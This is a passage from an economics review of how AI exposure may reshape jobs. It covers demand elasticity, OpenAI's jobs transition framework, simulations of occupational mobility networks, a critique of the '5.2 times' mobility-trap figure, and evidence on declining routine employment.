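The practice manager and tax preparer from the previous section show the problem. AI speeds up four of the manager's minor tasks, but for the preparer it speeds up the one task clients pay for. If we score exposed tasks as 1 and others as 0, and weight them by time, both jobs have an average exposure of 0.4 and a concentration of 0.24, even though the preparer's job looks much less secure. Schmidt and colleagues' own checks give some support to Patterson's doubt, since the effect of concentration falls sharply and becomes imprecise once they account for how much manual and cognitive work each occupation involves.

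The team assumed that AI could do all cognitive tasks that take less than a year to learn, and that tasks taking one to five years would be half exposed. They also assumed that AI's price would fall by 14% a year, as computer prices did. Their model predicts that, over the next decade, labour demand in the most educated occupations will fall by 0.65% a year relative to the least educated. This would partly reverse the twentieth-century pattern, in which technology favoured educated workers by about 1.1 points a year. The model also predicts relative declines for clerical, managerial and mostly female occupations.

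Using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings raises the prediction from 0.65% to 1.21%, so its size depends heavily on what AI is assumed to be able to do. The assumption that AI can't do tasks requiring more than five years' training already looks too cautious, given that AI systems prove new theorems. Kerr objects that developers are also combining AI with robots. If that works, he thinks "all bets are off" about which occupations face the greatest threat.

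The historical evidence on the direction of the effect is also mixed. Technology aimed at cognitive tasks was associated with faster employment growth between 1910 and 1970 but slower growth after 1960, probably because computers could replace some office work that earlier machines had only supported.

### Whether demand makes up the difference

When AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it. The effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

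Take a translation agency that charges £100 for a document, of which £60 pays for labour. AI halves the time needed for 40% of the work, so each document takes 20% less labour. If the agency passes on the whole saving and the AI costs nothing, labour costs £48 and the price falls by 12%, to £88. With a constant elasticity $\varepsilon$, employment changes by the factor

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = 0.80 \times 0.88^{-\varepsilon}$$

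| Elasticity of demand | Documents translated | Employment | Translators, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +7% | −15% | 85 |
| 1.5 | +21% | −3% | 97 |
| 2 | +29% | +3% | 103 |

Employment stays the same if the elasticity of demand is about 1.75. This break-even elasticity is well above 1 because a 20% cut in labour lowers the price by only 12%. If the agency kept half the saving as profit, the price would fall by 6% and the break-even elasticity would be about 3.6, and paying for the AI would also raise it.

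Demand for some services won't grow that much. Few households would file more tax returns if each one cost less. But for other services, a high price keeps many customers away. A small manufacturer that has never translated its manuals might start if the price fell far enough, and software seems to have many possible uses that nobody has yet paid for.

Few good estimates of demand elasticity exist for single occupations. Schmidt and colleagues use 1.34, taken from earlier research, as the elasticity of demand for an occupation's output within an industry. In the translation example, that would mean about 5% fewer translators. A forecaster would need the elasticity for translation in particular, because plausible values imply outcomes ranging from growth to steep decline in the number of translators.

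Customers who save £12 on a document will spend it on something else, which may also create jobs in other occupations. Schmidt and colleagues find that employment grows 8 to 10 points faster over a decade in industries where the growth of patenting is one standard deviation higher. Patterson points out that the patents include inventions that expanded the market without automating anything, such as the equipment that made long-distance calls possible. The finding therefore doesn't measure how many jobs automation creates. Even if automation adds jobs to the economy as a whole, the number of jobs for translators may fall.

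### New tasks

Employment can also recover if people find new kinds of work to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish two opposing effects. The displacement effect occurs when machines take over some tasks that people used to do (here "displacement" refers to tasks rather than to workers losing their jobs), and the reinstatement effect occurs when new tasks appear for people. New tasks always raise the demand for labour, whereas automation raises it only if the productivity gain is large enough.

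This effect has been large in the past. The economist David Autor told MIT News that about six in ten jobs people do now didn't exist in 1940 (*Most work is new work, US census data shows*). Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026) reports a later study by Autor and colleagues, in which 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the new work appeared before 1970 or the studies count it differently.

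But new tasks don't necessarily appear as fast as machines take over old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. New work may also do little for the people who lose their jobs. According to the Stone Center summary, workers under 30 are the most likely to be in new work and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely.

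### OpenAI's framework

In *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) tries to combine several of these premises into one classification. Richmond wrote it for OpenAI, which sells AI systems and has an interest in persuading governments that their effects are manageable. The framework covers more than 900 US occupations and adds two measures to exposure.

Human necessity is the need for a person in the job, whatever AI can do. The reason may be physical (a plumber), legal (a judge) or relational (a teacher). Court reporters have some of the highest exposure scores, but in most jurisdictions a human still has to certify the transcript. The other measure is the elasticity of demand for the occupation's output.

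Richmond then sorts occupations with three questions. If AI can't do much of the work, the occupation goes into the group with less immediate change. If AI can, but demand is likely to grow enough, the occupation goes into the group that grows. Richmond splits the remaining occupations by whether they still need a person.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Share of task time AI could affect | Share also matched by ChatGPT use |
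|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% |

Richmond warns that these are not forecasts of job loss. The figure of 18% is easy to misread in the other direction too, because employment may also fall in occupations that reorganise. A court may always need a human lawyer, but if each lawyer can take on twice as many cases, the country may need fewer of them. Together, the two groups where employment may fall contain 42% of jobs. (The report also gives 25% for the reorganising group in one place.)

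Which group an occupation falls into depends on Richmond's thresholds and definitions. In one chart, an occupation counts as highly exposed if AI is strongly applicable to about 15 hours of a 40-hour week. The definition of human necessity leaves out customers' preference for dealing with a person, so the work of customer service representatives doesn't count as needing a human. Including that preference would presumably move them out of the high-risk group.

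The elasticities are the weakest part, as Richmond acknowledges. They come from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4, which estimated how much more of each occupation's output people would want if its price fell by 10%. Richmond says the estimates are largely consistent with published research, but those for teachers are between 0.3 and 0.45, while the study cited for comparison found 0.72.

Richmond also doesn't state what share of the price is labour, although the size of the growing group depends on it. The break-even elasticity would be 1 if labour were the whole price, but it is about 1.75 in the translation example. The estimates in Richmond's chart run from 0 to about 1.8, so hardly any occupation would grow if labour were 60% of the price.

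Richmond checks the framework against ChatGPT data and reports about three times as much use in high-risk jobs as in jobs facing less immediate pressure. This is weak support for the two new measures. Use is almost as high in the jobs predicted to grow as in those at high risk, so it mostly follows exposure. The usage score is also defined so that it can't exceed theoretical exposure. It compares each task's share of ChatGPT use with its share of working time, so it would stay the same if everyone used ChatGPT half as much. The 23.8% is therefore not an adoption rate.

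Unemployment hasn't yet risen more in the exposed groups either. Between early 2024 and early 2026, the rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three exposed groups and by 0.6 percentage points in the group with less immediate change.

The framework improves on an exposure score mainly by making its assumptions about demand and human necessity explicit, so that others can replace them. Nearly all of its inputs came from OpenAI, as did most of the researchers who produced the original exposure ratings. Independent estimates of the elasticities would be a good first replacement.

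### People, hours, pay or hiring

If demand for translators fell by 15%, attrition could probably absorb the drop over five years, but not within one. Employers could also keep everyone and cut a 40-hour week to 34 hours, although most workers would want to keep their old pay and many employers would rather have fewer people.

Reduced hiring doesn't seem to explain all of the historical decline. Schmidt and colleagues followed age groups between censuses and found that, over ten years, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 9% fewer young entrants, but also with 11% fewer workers among those who were 46 to 65 at the start. The census doesn't show how many of those older workers were laid off and how many retired or moved to other work.

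Pay may fall by more than employment. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, a 1% fall in an occupation's relative wage comes with only a 0.42% fall in its employment. Employment may even rise while pay falls, as in Autor and Thompson's work on automating expert tasks, which Joshua Gans discusses in EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*. If untrained people can repair aircraft with an AI headset, airlines might employ more people in maintenance, but today's mechanics would be worse off.

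Employers may also redesign jobs, which makes the effect on pay harder to measure. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a study can get even the direction of AI's effect on wages wrong if it assumes that jobs are fixed. So an exposure score alone doesn't show whether workers will lose or gain employment or pay.

### Finding comparable work

Workers who lose their jobs may have skills that few other employers want, and they may be competing with thousands of people from the same occupation. AI could also be reducing demand in the occupations they would usually move to.

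But many workers have skills that transfer easily. Kerr notes that the census classified video rental staff as retail sales clerks, and that they could look for work in any other shop when streaming closed theirs. An industry can disappear while most of its workers find similar jobs elsewhere. Transferable skills help less when a technology affects the same occupation in every industry at once, as AI may do with customer service. A customer service agent who loses a bank job to AI may find that insurance companies have also stopped hiring. How many workers have realistic alternatives depends on the links between occupations, which the next section covers.

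### When AI can do nearly everything

Most reasons for doubting the argument assume that AI leaves people a substantial part of the work. Forecasters who expect AI to do nearly all of an occupation's tasks have a good case that past experience is a poor guide.

To see why, suppose that in the translation example the elasticity of demand is 2, which was high enough for employment to grow in the original version, and that AI still costs nothing.

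| Fall in labour per document | Fall in price | Break-even elasticity | Change in employment at an elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 1.75 | +3% |
| 50% | 30% | 1.9 | +2% |
| 90% | 54% | 3.0 | −53% |
| 99% | 59% | 5.1 | −94% |

Labour accounts for £60 of the £100 price, so cheaper labour can't cut the price by more than 60%. At an elasticity of 2, demand can grow to at most 6.25 times its original level, while the labour needed for each document can fall almost to zero. An occupation could therefore add jobs for years as AI improves and then lose most of them. If AI also made the agency's other inputs cheaper, demand would grow further. But estimates from past price changes don't show whether customers would keep buying more after the price fell by 50% or 90%.

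Moving to other tasks within the occupation also stops helping workers as average exposure approaches 1. If each task has an exposure of either 0 or 1, and the average is $m$, concentration is at most $m(1-m)$. This limit is 0.25 when average exposure is 0.5, but only 0.09 at 0.9 and zero at 1. The restaurant manager in the earlier example becomes more valuable when AI takes over scheduling, but not if it then takes over staff training too. New tasks would help only if people remained better or cheaper than AI at doing them.

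Economists disagree about how close any occupation is to this point. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI's lack of reliability to keep experts involved in most cases, at least for now. Richmond accepts that automation could eventually make output so cheap and abundant that demand no longer protects employment, but doesn't say when. If that happened, the number of jobs left would depend mostly on how many people were still needed to meet legal requirements, do physical work and serve customers who prefer a person.

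## Joining exposure to predicted moves

When an occupation shrinks, some of its workers have several good alternatives and others have none. An exposure score doesn't distinguish between them. Records of past moves can help because they show where people in the same occupation went before, and several research teams have combined these records with exposure scores. Some put the scores into a simulated labour market. Others label the old and new occupations in each recorded move by how exposed they are, or by how fast they are likely to grow. The results are more informative than exposure alone, but they rest on assumptions that may fail when AI starts to replace people in large numbers.

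### A simulated labour market

In *Occupational mobility and automation* (2021), del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues simulated the American labour market as a network of 464 occupations. A link runs from one occupation to another if workers have moved that way, and its weight depends on how many did. An earlier version, *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019), explains that the moves come from monthly survey records for January 2010 to January 2017. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of people leaving occupation $i$ who went to occupation $j$, the weights are

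$$A_{ii} = r, \qquad A_{ij} = (1-r)\,P_{ij} \ \text{ for } j \neq i$$

where $r$ is the chance that someone who changes jobs stays in the same occupation. In the earlier version it is 0.55 for every occupation.

The simulation runs in steps of just under seven weeks. In each step:

1. Employers dismiss some workers and open some vacancies at random. If an occupation has more jobs than employers want, they dismiss extra workers. If it has fewer, they open extra vacancies.
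2. Each unemployed worker applies for one vacancy.
3. Employers pick one applicant at random for each vacancy. Vacancies without applicants stay open.

The chance that an unemployed worker from occupation $i$ applies to occupation $j$ depends on the link between them and on the number of vacancies, $v_j$:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{v_j A_{ij}}{\sum_l v_l A_{il}}$$

Suppose an unemployed filing clerk has link weights of 0.55 to filing, 0.27 to reception work and 0.18 to shop work, and that these occupations have 10, 20 and 50 vacancies. The probability that the clerk applies is 28% for a filing job, 27% for a reception job and 45% for a shop job. If automation cuts the filing vacancies to two, the probabilities become 7%, 35% and 58%. Accounting for vacancies is an advance on CAREER and LABOR-LLM, which have no data on them, but the link weights never change.

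To add automation, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues took Frey and Osborne's probability that computers could do an occupation's work and treated it as the share of the occupation's hours that machines take over. They acknowledge that the probability doesn't mean this and say they did it for simplicity. They then shortened everyone's working week so that the total number of jobs stayed the same. If occupation $i$ has $e_i$ workers and an automation level of $p_i$, and the average level across all workers is $\bar p$, employers eventually want

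$$d_i = e_i\,\frac{1-p_i}{1-\bar p}$$

workers. For example, take two occupations with 100 workers each and automation levels of 0.9 and 0.1. Machines take over half of all hours, everyone's week halves, and employers end up wanting 20 workers in one occupation and 180 in the other. An occupation shrinks only if its automation level is above average. The change takes 30 years, with most of it in about ten.

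The simulation estimates how much extra unemployment arises because new jobs are in different occupations from the lost ones. It can't forecast how many jobs AI will destroy, because it replaces every lost job with a new one.

### Unemployment with and without barriers

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the same shock on the real network and on one where anyone can move equally easily to any occupation.

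| | Real network | Anyone can move anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment before the shock | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Unemployment at its peak | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Long-term unemployment before the shock | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Long-term unemployment at its peak | 2.6% | Almost unchanged |

"Long-term" here means more than 27 weeks. Unemployment rises by 1.4 percentage points on the real network and by 0.6 on the unrestricted network, so more than half of the rise comes from the difficulty of changing occupation. After the shock, unemployment on the real network settles at 5.1%, slightly below its starting level, apparently because a larger share of jobs is then in occupations with many links to one another.

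When the team used the machine-learning scores of Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock instead, total unemployment hardly changed. Those scores are similar for most occupations, so they shift little demand between them. In this model, unemployment depends on how unevenly exposure is spread across occupations, not on its overall level. If every occupation had an automation level of 0.9, everyone would work a tenth of their present hours and nobody would need to change occupation.

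The results for single occupations are the best argument for using a network, because a ranking by exposure alone would get some of them wrong. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have an automation level of about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by roughly 17% among pharmacy aides, who can easily move into growing occupations. Long-term unemployment also rises among childcare workers, despite their low automation level, because people from more automated occupations look for childcare jobs.

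Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose the model's settings to reproduce how American unemployment and vacancies moved together from 2008 to 2018. They acknowledge that this may be overfitting, though choosing the settings a different way gave similar overall results. A good fit to two national totals is weak evidence that the model's predictions for a single occupation, such as pharmacy aides, are accurate. The model also leaves out wages and lets workers move anywhere in the country at no cost. The finding that low-paid occupations suffer most from their position in the network holds for Frey and Osborne's scores but not for the machine-learning ones.

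### Moves between exposed occupations

Other researchers have looked at which kinds of occupation people actually moved between, instead of simulating moves. Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2024) did this for Brazil and the UK in *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. They divided exposed occupations by complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to help their workers rather than replace them.

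In both countries, college-educated workers often moved from exposed occupations with low complementarity to exposed occupations with high complementarity, especially when young. Brazilian workers without a college education were much more likely than graduates to leave relatively well-paid exposed jobs for jobs with low exposure. Cazzaniga and colleagues conclude that these non-graduates risk losing income if AI reduces demand for the exposed jobs.

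Many of these moves are probably ordinary career progress, in which a junior analyst becomes a manager after a few years, so they may not show that graduates have a way out of exposed work. That route depends on firms still hiring junior analysts. If AI does the junior work, today's juniors may still get promoted, but firms will hire fewer people after them.

*How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026), an April 2026 report from the Brookings Institution and Opportunity@Work, is about this kind of loss among workers without a four-year degree. It uses the term "Gateway" jobs for occupations that have let people in low-paid work build the skills for better-paid work. Customer service is an example. In *Written Testimony of Justin Heck, Opportunity@Work*, Heck (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that workers move into customer service from jobs such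 as cashier or receptionist and go on to jobs such as human resources assistant or wholesale sales representative. Opportunity@Work campaigns for employers to hire on skills instead of degrees.

The main figures are:

- More than 70 million American workers have built their skills without a four-year degree.
- About 15.6 million of them are in the most exposed quarter of jobs.
- Nearly 11 million of those 15.6 million are in Gateway occupations.
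- Almost half of the pathways from Gateway jobs to better-paid ones are highly exposed.

Heck also reports that 60 million people work in Gateway jobs and that 62% of them have no four-year degree. Together, these figures imply that about 30% of non-graduates in Gateway jobs are highly exposed, compared with about 14% of non-graduates in other jobs. So AI exposure does seem to be disproportionately high in the middle of the ladder. The figure for pathways is harder to interpret, since far more people follow some pathways than others.

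None of these numbers is a count of people who will lose a job or miss a promotion, but news coverage can inflate them. Route Fifty's *Report warns of AI's impact on non-college grads' careers* (2026) says the researchers warned that AI threatens to disrupt all 70 million. That is more than four times the number in highly exposed jobs.

### Who could cope with losing a job

In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of American workers, on how well the people in them could cope if displaced. Their score, which they call adaptive capacity, gives equal weight to four components and doesn't use past moves.

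| Component | How they measure it | Correlation with AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median wealth that workers could quickly spend, after unsecured debts | 0.59 |
| Location | How densely employed the areas are where they work | 0.43 |
| Transferable skills | Similarity to other occupations' skills and activities | 0.23 |
| Age (counts against) | Share of workers aged 55 or older | 0.15 |

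The components are put on a common scale and averaged, and the result is converted to a percentile. An occupation at 0.75 has a higher score than the occupations of 75% of American workers. The exposure measure is Eloundou and colleagues' beta score.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, such as marketing managers and web designers. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. They include 2.5 million general office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants. About 86% of the 6.1 million are women (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*).

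If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, we would expect about 18.5 million exposed workers to be above the median for adaptive capacity and 9.3 million to be in the bottom quarter. Exposed workers are better placed to adapt than average, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.50.

But savings account for over half of the correlation between the index and exposure. From the correlations Manning and Aguirre report, I calculate that without savings, the index's correlation with exposure would be only about 0.30. Savings help families a great deal by letting people pay their bills during a longer job search. But they don't create vacancies, and Manning and Aguirre report limited evidence that they lead to better-paid jobs. We therefore can't conclude that 26.5 million people have other jobs to move to.

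The component closest to that question is transferable skills. For occupation $i$, it is

$$T_i = \frac{\sum_j E_j\, s_{ij}\,(1+g_j)}{\sum_j E_j\,(1+g_j)}$$

where $E_j$ is the number of people in occupation $j$, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the two occupations, and $g_j$ is the official projection of how much occupation $j$ will grow over ten years. The projections make little difference here. If two occupations are the same size, one projected to shrink by 10% gets a weight of 0.9, and one projected to grow by 10% gets 1.1. A clerk whose skills suit only shrinking occupations can therefore score nearly as well as one whose skills suit growing ones.

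### The "5.2 times" result

The published abstract of *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, by Xi Song, Jennie Brand, Sukie Xiuqi Yang and Michael Lachanski, describes workers in exposed, declining occupations as "5.2 times more likely to move into another declining occupation" than into a growing one. In the study's own data, the ratio of such workers entering declining occupations to those entering growing ones is nowhere near five to one, although most readers would take the abstract to mean that.

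Song's team used 2018 to 2024 data from a yearly supplement to the Current Population Survey that covers people's present job and their longest job in the previous year. They kept workers who started in an occupation where more than half of tasks were exposed on Eloundou and colleagues' broadest measure. They labelled occupations as growing, stable or declining using official ten-year projections. An occupation counts as declining if its employment is projected to fall by at least 1% or 2% over the decade, depending on the year. The average projected fall among declining occupations is about 9%.

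The shares of movers who made each kind of move give the following picture.

| Workers leaving | Enter a declining occupation | Enter a stable occupation | Enter a growing occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declining occupation | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| A stable occupation | 23% | 47% | 29% |
| A growing occupation | 18% | 33% | 50% |

People who left a declining occupation were about 1.4 times as likely to enter another declining one as to enter a growing one. More than 60% of them left declining occupations altogether. People leaving declining occupations entered growing ones almost as often as people leaving stable occupations did.

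The 5.2 comes from a statistical model in which the chance of entering an occupation is proportional to its size, multiplied by a factor that depends on its outlook. For people leaving declining occupations, with stable destinations set at 1, the coefficients in the appendix to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* give

$$e^{0.392+0.501} = 2.44 \ \text{(declining)}, \qquad e^{-0.848+0.084} = 0.47 \ \text{(growing)}$$

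and 2.44 divided by 0.47 is 5.2. So the number compares a declining occupation with a growing occupation of the same size. In reality, growing occupations together employ about twice as many people as declining ones, which gives workers many more chances to enter them. Correcting the ratio of 1.4 for size raises it to about 2.8. The remaining gap is probably there because the coefficients describe one reference type of worker, with a particular age, sex and education, and not the average mover.

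A size-adjusted ratio is reasonable to calculate, and it suggests that growing occupations are harder to enter than expected for their size. But it doesn't measure how likely a worker is to end up in one.

A note under the study's diagram defines the two numbers as comparisons with workers leaving stable occupations, but this doesn't match the coefficients. Under that definition, the numbers would be $e^{0.501} = 1.65$ and $e^{0.084} = 1.09$. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.5, and the unadjusted shares give a similar figure of 1.7. Workers leaving declining occupations therefore lean moderately more towards other declining occupations than workers leaving stable ones do. The published version has the same coefficients and still reports 5.2 in its abstract.

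The abstract's other striking figure has a similar problem. It states that nearly 70% experience "downward or lateral mobility", which sounds like a description of everyone leaving a declining occupation. In the text of *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, 70% is the figure for people who move from one declining occupation to another. Moving up here means entering an occupation whose median pay is at least 5% higher, and the estimates are for white, non-Hispanic workers aged 35 to 56 with a high school education. Among such workers, about 41% of those leaving declining occupations moved up, compared with 34% of those leaving stable occupations and 31% of those leaving growing ones. So 69% of the people leaving growing occupations didn't move up either. (Workers in declining occupations start from lower pay, which makes it easier to move up.)

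An earlier paper by the same team, *Trapped in Declining Occupations* (Song, Brand and colleagues, 2026), reports that moves from declining to growing occupations are 5% of all moves. The share is small partly because most movers don't start in a declining occupation. In the newer study, these moves are 7.4% of all moves but 28% of those that start in a declining occupation.

Workers who entered a declining occupation were less likely to move up than those who entered other occupations, about 25% compared with 34%. People who left one declining occupation were also more likely than other movers to enter another. But workers in declining occupations weren't unusually mobile. About 10.1% changed occupation in a year, the same as in stable occupations and barely more than the 9.5% in growing ones. The analysis of destinations leaves out anyone who lost a job and hadn't found another by the time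 of the survey, and these would be the people most obviously trapped.

### Past moves as a guide to forced ones

To get from any of these studies to a forecast of what exposed workers will do, a forecaster has to make some or all of these assumptions:

- Past moves show which moves are feasible.
- People who chose to move resemble people who have to.
- Workers keep moving at the same rates when many leave at once.
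- The destinations have room for them.
- The destinations aren't exposed themselves.
- Occupations keep the content that made the moves possible.

Survey data can show that a move between two occupations is possible, but they are much weaker evidence that a move is impossible. A network of 464 occupations has about 215,000 possible moves between them, while Song's team found fewer than 47,000 movers in seven years of survey data. Many feasible moves must therefore be missing or recorded for only one or two people. Coding errors also create false links, mostly between occupations with similar descriptions. Song's team avoided linking monthly records for this reason, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues built their network from linked monthly records.

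Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also concede that they needed data on which occupations workers would apply to, but had to use data on which ones they moved into, which partly depends on whom employers hire. They built their simulation from these real moves, so the 0.97 correlation they report between simulated and real moves is less impressive than it looks.

Comparing skills is one way to find moves that nobody has made yet. Dworkin (2019) linked occupations by the skills, knowledge and abilities they need in *Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs*, and found that these links make the effects of automation worse for some sectors and milder for others. But skill similarity can make a move look easier than it is. Manning and Aguirre's measure is the same in both directions, so it treats moving from pharmacy aide to pharmacist as no harder than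 the reverse. Data on past moves would show the difference, because pharmacists need a degree and a licence. I would trust a route more if it appeared in both kinds of data.

The assumption about forced moves looks weaker. These surveys mostly don't separate people who left for a better job from people whose employer dismissed them. Movers are also younger than the workforce as a whole. In Song's data, 42% of people who changed occupation were 35 or under, compared with 31% of those who stayed. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which older people who lost their jobs were less likely to retrain, relocate or switch occupations. A 58-year-old secretary who loses her job will probably not follow the routes that 27-year-old secretaries took by choice. She might also accept work that none of them would have considered, so the mistake can go in both directions. (The next section covers what happens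 to displaced workers' earnings.)

### When many people move at once

Rates of moving between occupations have changed even without a sudden shock from AI. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, found that American workers' chances of moving to a better-paid occupation have fallen sharply since 2000, partly because of industrial robots. Song's team reports that workers in growing occupations changed occupation more often than those in stable ones from 2000 to 2020, but less often in the newer data. A forecast that assumed the old rates would continue would have been wrong about both trends.

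A large wave of displaced workers would change the rates more directly, by competing for the same vacancies. In the network model, if workers send $s$ applications for $v$ vacancies in an occupation, employers fill about

$$v\left(1-e^{-s/v}\right)$$

of them. Suppose a city has 100 childcare vacancies and 50 applicants. Employers hire about 39 of them, so each applicant has a 79% chance. (Some miss out because two people have applied for the same vacancy while others have no applicants.) If 150 former office workers also apply, employers hire about 86 people, and everyone's chance falls to 43%. That includes the experienced childcare workers, whose own jobs AI never touched. A table of past moves would predict that the office workers find childcare jobs at the old rate, and that nothing happens to the childcare workers.

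Adaptive capacity scores have the same weakness. Most of the evidence behind them comes from local events, such as a plant closing while similar employers nearby stay open. Manning and colleagues warn that if AI affects a group of related occupations at once, the number of available jobs may matter more than the characteristics of individual workers.

Whether workers can move into the predicted occupations depends on hiring, which most of these studies don't observe. Song's team uses an occupation's size as a stand-in for its vacancies, but two occupations with 100,000 workers each can have very different turnover. If 17% leave one of them every year and 3% leave the other, employers need to replace 17,000 people a year in the first and 3,000 in the second.

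Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues do model vacancies, but they keep the total number of jobs constant by assuming a shorter working week, which few employers have offered. When they let total demand for labour fall instead, the shock displaced more workers in every occupation. The model also leaves out wages, which may make its unemployment figures too high. If many applicants drove down pay for childcare, for example, more families might hire someone, so fewer people would be unemployed but many would earn less. The model's unemployment figures could therefore be too high or too low, and they don't measure lost pay.

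### Exposed destinations and changing jobs

Workers tend to move between similar occupations, and AI tends to affect similar occupations together. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suspected that automation did lasting damage in their network simulation because neighbouring occupations had similar automation levels, which left some workers with no good alternative nearby. They tested this by shuffling the levels at random across the network, and the results supported their explanation.

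A forecaster can make a rough check without a simulation, by averaging the exposure of the places where an occupation's leavers usually go:

$$\text{destination exposure}_i = \sum_{j\neq i} P_{ij}\,S_j$$

Here $S_j$ is the exposure score of occupation $j$. Two occupations with the same score can differ in destination exposure. Suppose payroll clerks and hotel receptionists both score 0.6. If half of the payroll clerks who leave go to bookkeeping (0.8) and half to general office work (0.6), their destination exposure is 0.7. If half of the receptionists who leave go to bar work (0.1) and half to event management (0.5), theirs is 0.3.

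Even so, an exposed destination can be a good one. Information security analysts and statisticians are both highly exposed and officially projected to grow, while similarly exposed typists and telephone operators are projected to decline. The graduates in the IMF study mostly moved from one exposed occupation to another, and the moves probably left them better off. Destination exposure can help identify moves that may turn out badly, but like any exposure score, it leaves out factors such as demand and adoption.

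The last assumption, that the links between occupations stay fixed, gets the least attention. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues keep them fixed for 30 years and neither add nor remove occupations. Heck argues in his testimony that AI could break links without eliminating any jobs, by removing the work people learn from. For example, customer service staff learn to calm angry customers by dealing with them. If AI takes the calls and staff only supervise it, they may stay employed for years but no longer qualify for the next job up. Heck gives no data showing that this has happened. His argument seems plausible to me, though the effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

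AI could also create links between occupations that don't appear in past records. If a headset can guide an untrained person through an aircraft repair, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' example, a warehouse worker might be able to move into aircraft maintenance without years of training. Neither kind of change could appear in a network built from moves between 2010 and 2017, and both would take some years to show up in newer records.

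## What happens to workers when their occupation shrinks

An occupation can shrink because employers dismiss workers or because they hire fewer new ones. Studies of past declines suggest that reduced hiring often contributed more than dismissals. Much of the harm then falls on people who would have entered the occupation, but experienced workers can suffer too, because anyone who loses a job finds it harder to get another in the same occupation.

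### Fewer people entering routine jobs

The best-studied case is the decline of "routine" jobs, in which people follow well-defined procedures. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, counted office and sales work as routine, along with factory, construction, repair and transport work. The share of Americans aged 16 to 75 in such jobs fell from a peak of 36.1% before 1980 to 27.0% at the end of 2012. (This is a share of a growing population, so the number of routine jobs fell by less, if at all.)

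Cortes and colleagues linked people's answers to the Current Population Survey from one month to the next. They sorted everyone into ten groups: four of employed people, one for each kind of work (two routine and two non-routine); four of unemployed people, by the kind of work they last did; one of unemployed people with no recorded occupation; and one of people outside the labour force. They could then calculate employment in routine work from the size of each group and the monthly rates at which people moved between groups, much as a transition model's predictions add up to a headcount.

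To find out which flows mattered, they recalculated employment with some of the rates held at their average from before the decline and the others changing as they actually did. With entry from unemployment held at that average, for example, 30.3% of people would have had routine jobs at the end of 2012. That would have avoided 3.4 points of the 9.2-point fall, or 37%.

| Rates frozen at their earlier level | Share of the decline avoided by early 2007 | Share avoided by the end of 2012 |
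|---|---|---|
| From unemployment into routine jobs | 17% | 37% |
| From outside the labour force into routine jobs | 5% | 29% |
| From routine jobs to outside the labour force | 12% | 0% |
| All three | 34% | 64% |

A lower rate of entry into routine jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the decline in those jobs by 2012. Higher rates of exit, including into unemployment, account for hardly any of it.

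The case is weaker for the earlier years, because lower entry accounts for only about a fifth of the decline up to 2007. Some of the rest may come from direct moves between occupations. Cortes and colleagues left these moves out of this calculation because the survey recorded many false ones before 1994.

The result for 2012 also depends on the slow recovery from a deep recession, when jobs of all kinds were hard to find. But routine workers fared worse than others. An unemployed manual routine worker's monthly chance of finding another job of that kind fell from 23.1% in the late 1970s to 13.9% from 2009 to 2012. For office and sales workers, it fell from 15.8% in the 1980s to 7.9%. For the two non-routine groups, it fell by only about 3 percentage points.

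Evidence from Switzerland supports the main finding over a period that extends well past that recession. In *Routine job dynamics in the Swiss labor market*, Gschwendt found that lower entry into routine jobs accounted for almost all of the decline in Swiss routine employment between 1992 and 2018.

Ageing and rising education explain less than 10% of the American decline in routine office and sales work, and at most 30% of the decline in routine manual work. The main change was that people of a given age and education became less likely to enter these jobs. This drop was largest among those aged 16 to 34, as Cortes and colleagues report in a summary for VoxEU.

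### Layoffs without a way back

According to the same summary, changes in the rate at which workers quit or lose routine jobs account for very little of the decline. Many routine workers still lost their jobs, because the old rate already included many layoffs.

Suppose employers lay off 100 of 1,000 machinists in every recession. They used to rehire all 100 in the recovery, but now they rehire only 60, so the occupation shrinks by 4%. Because layoffs are no more common than before, the calculation above would count the whole decline as lower entry, even though 40 experienced machinists who expected to go back have lost their jobs.

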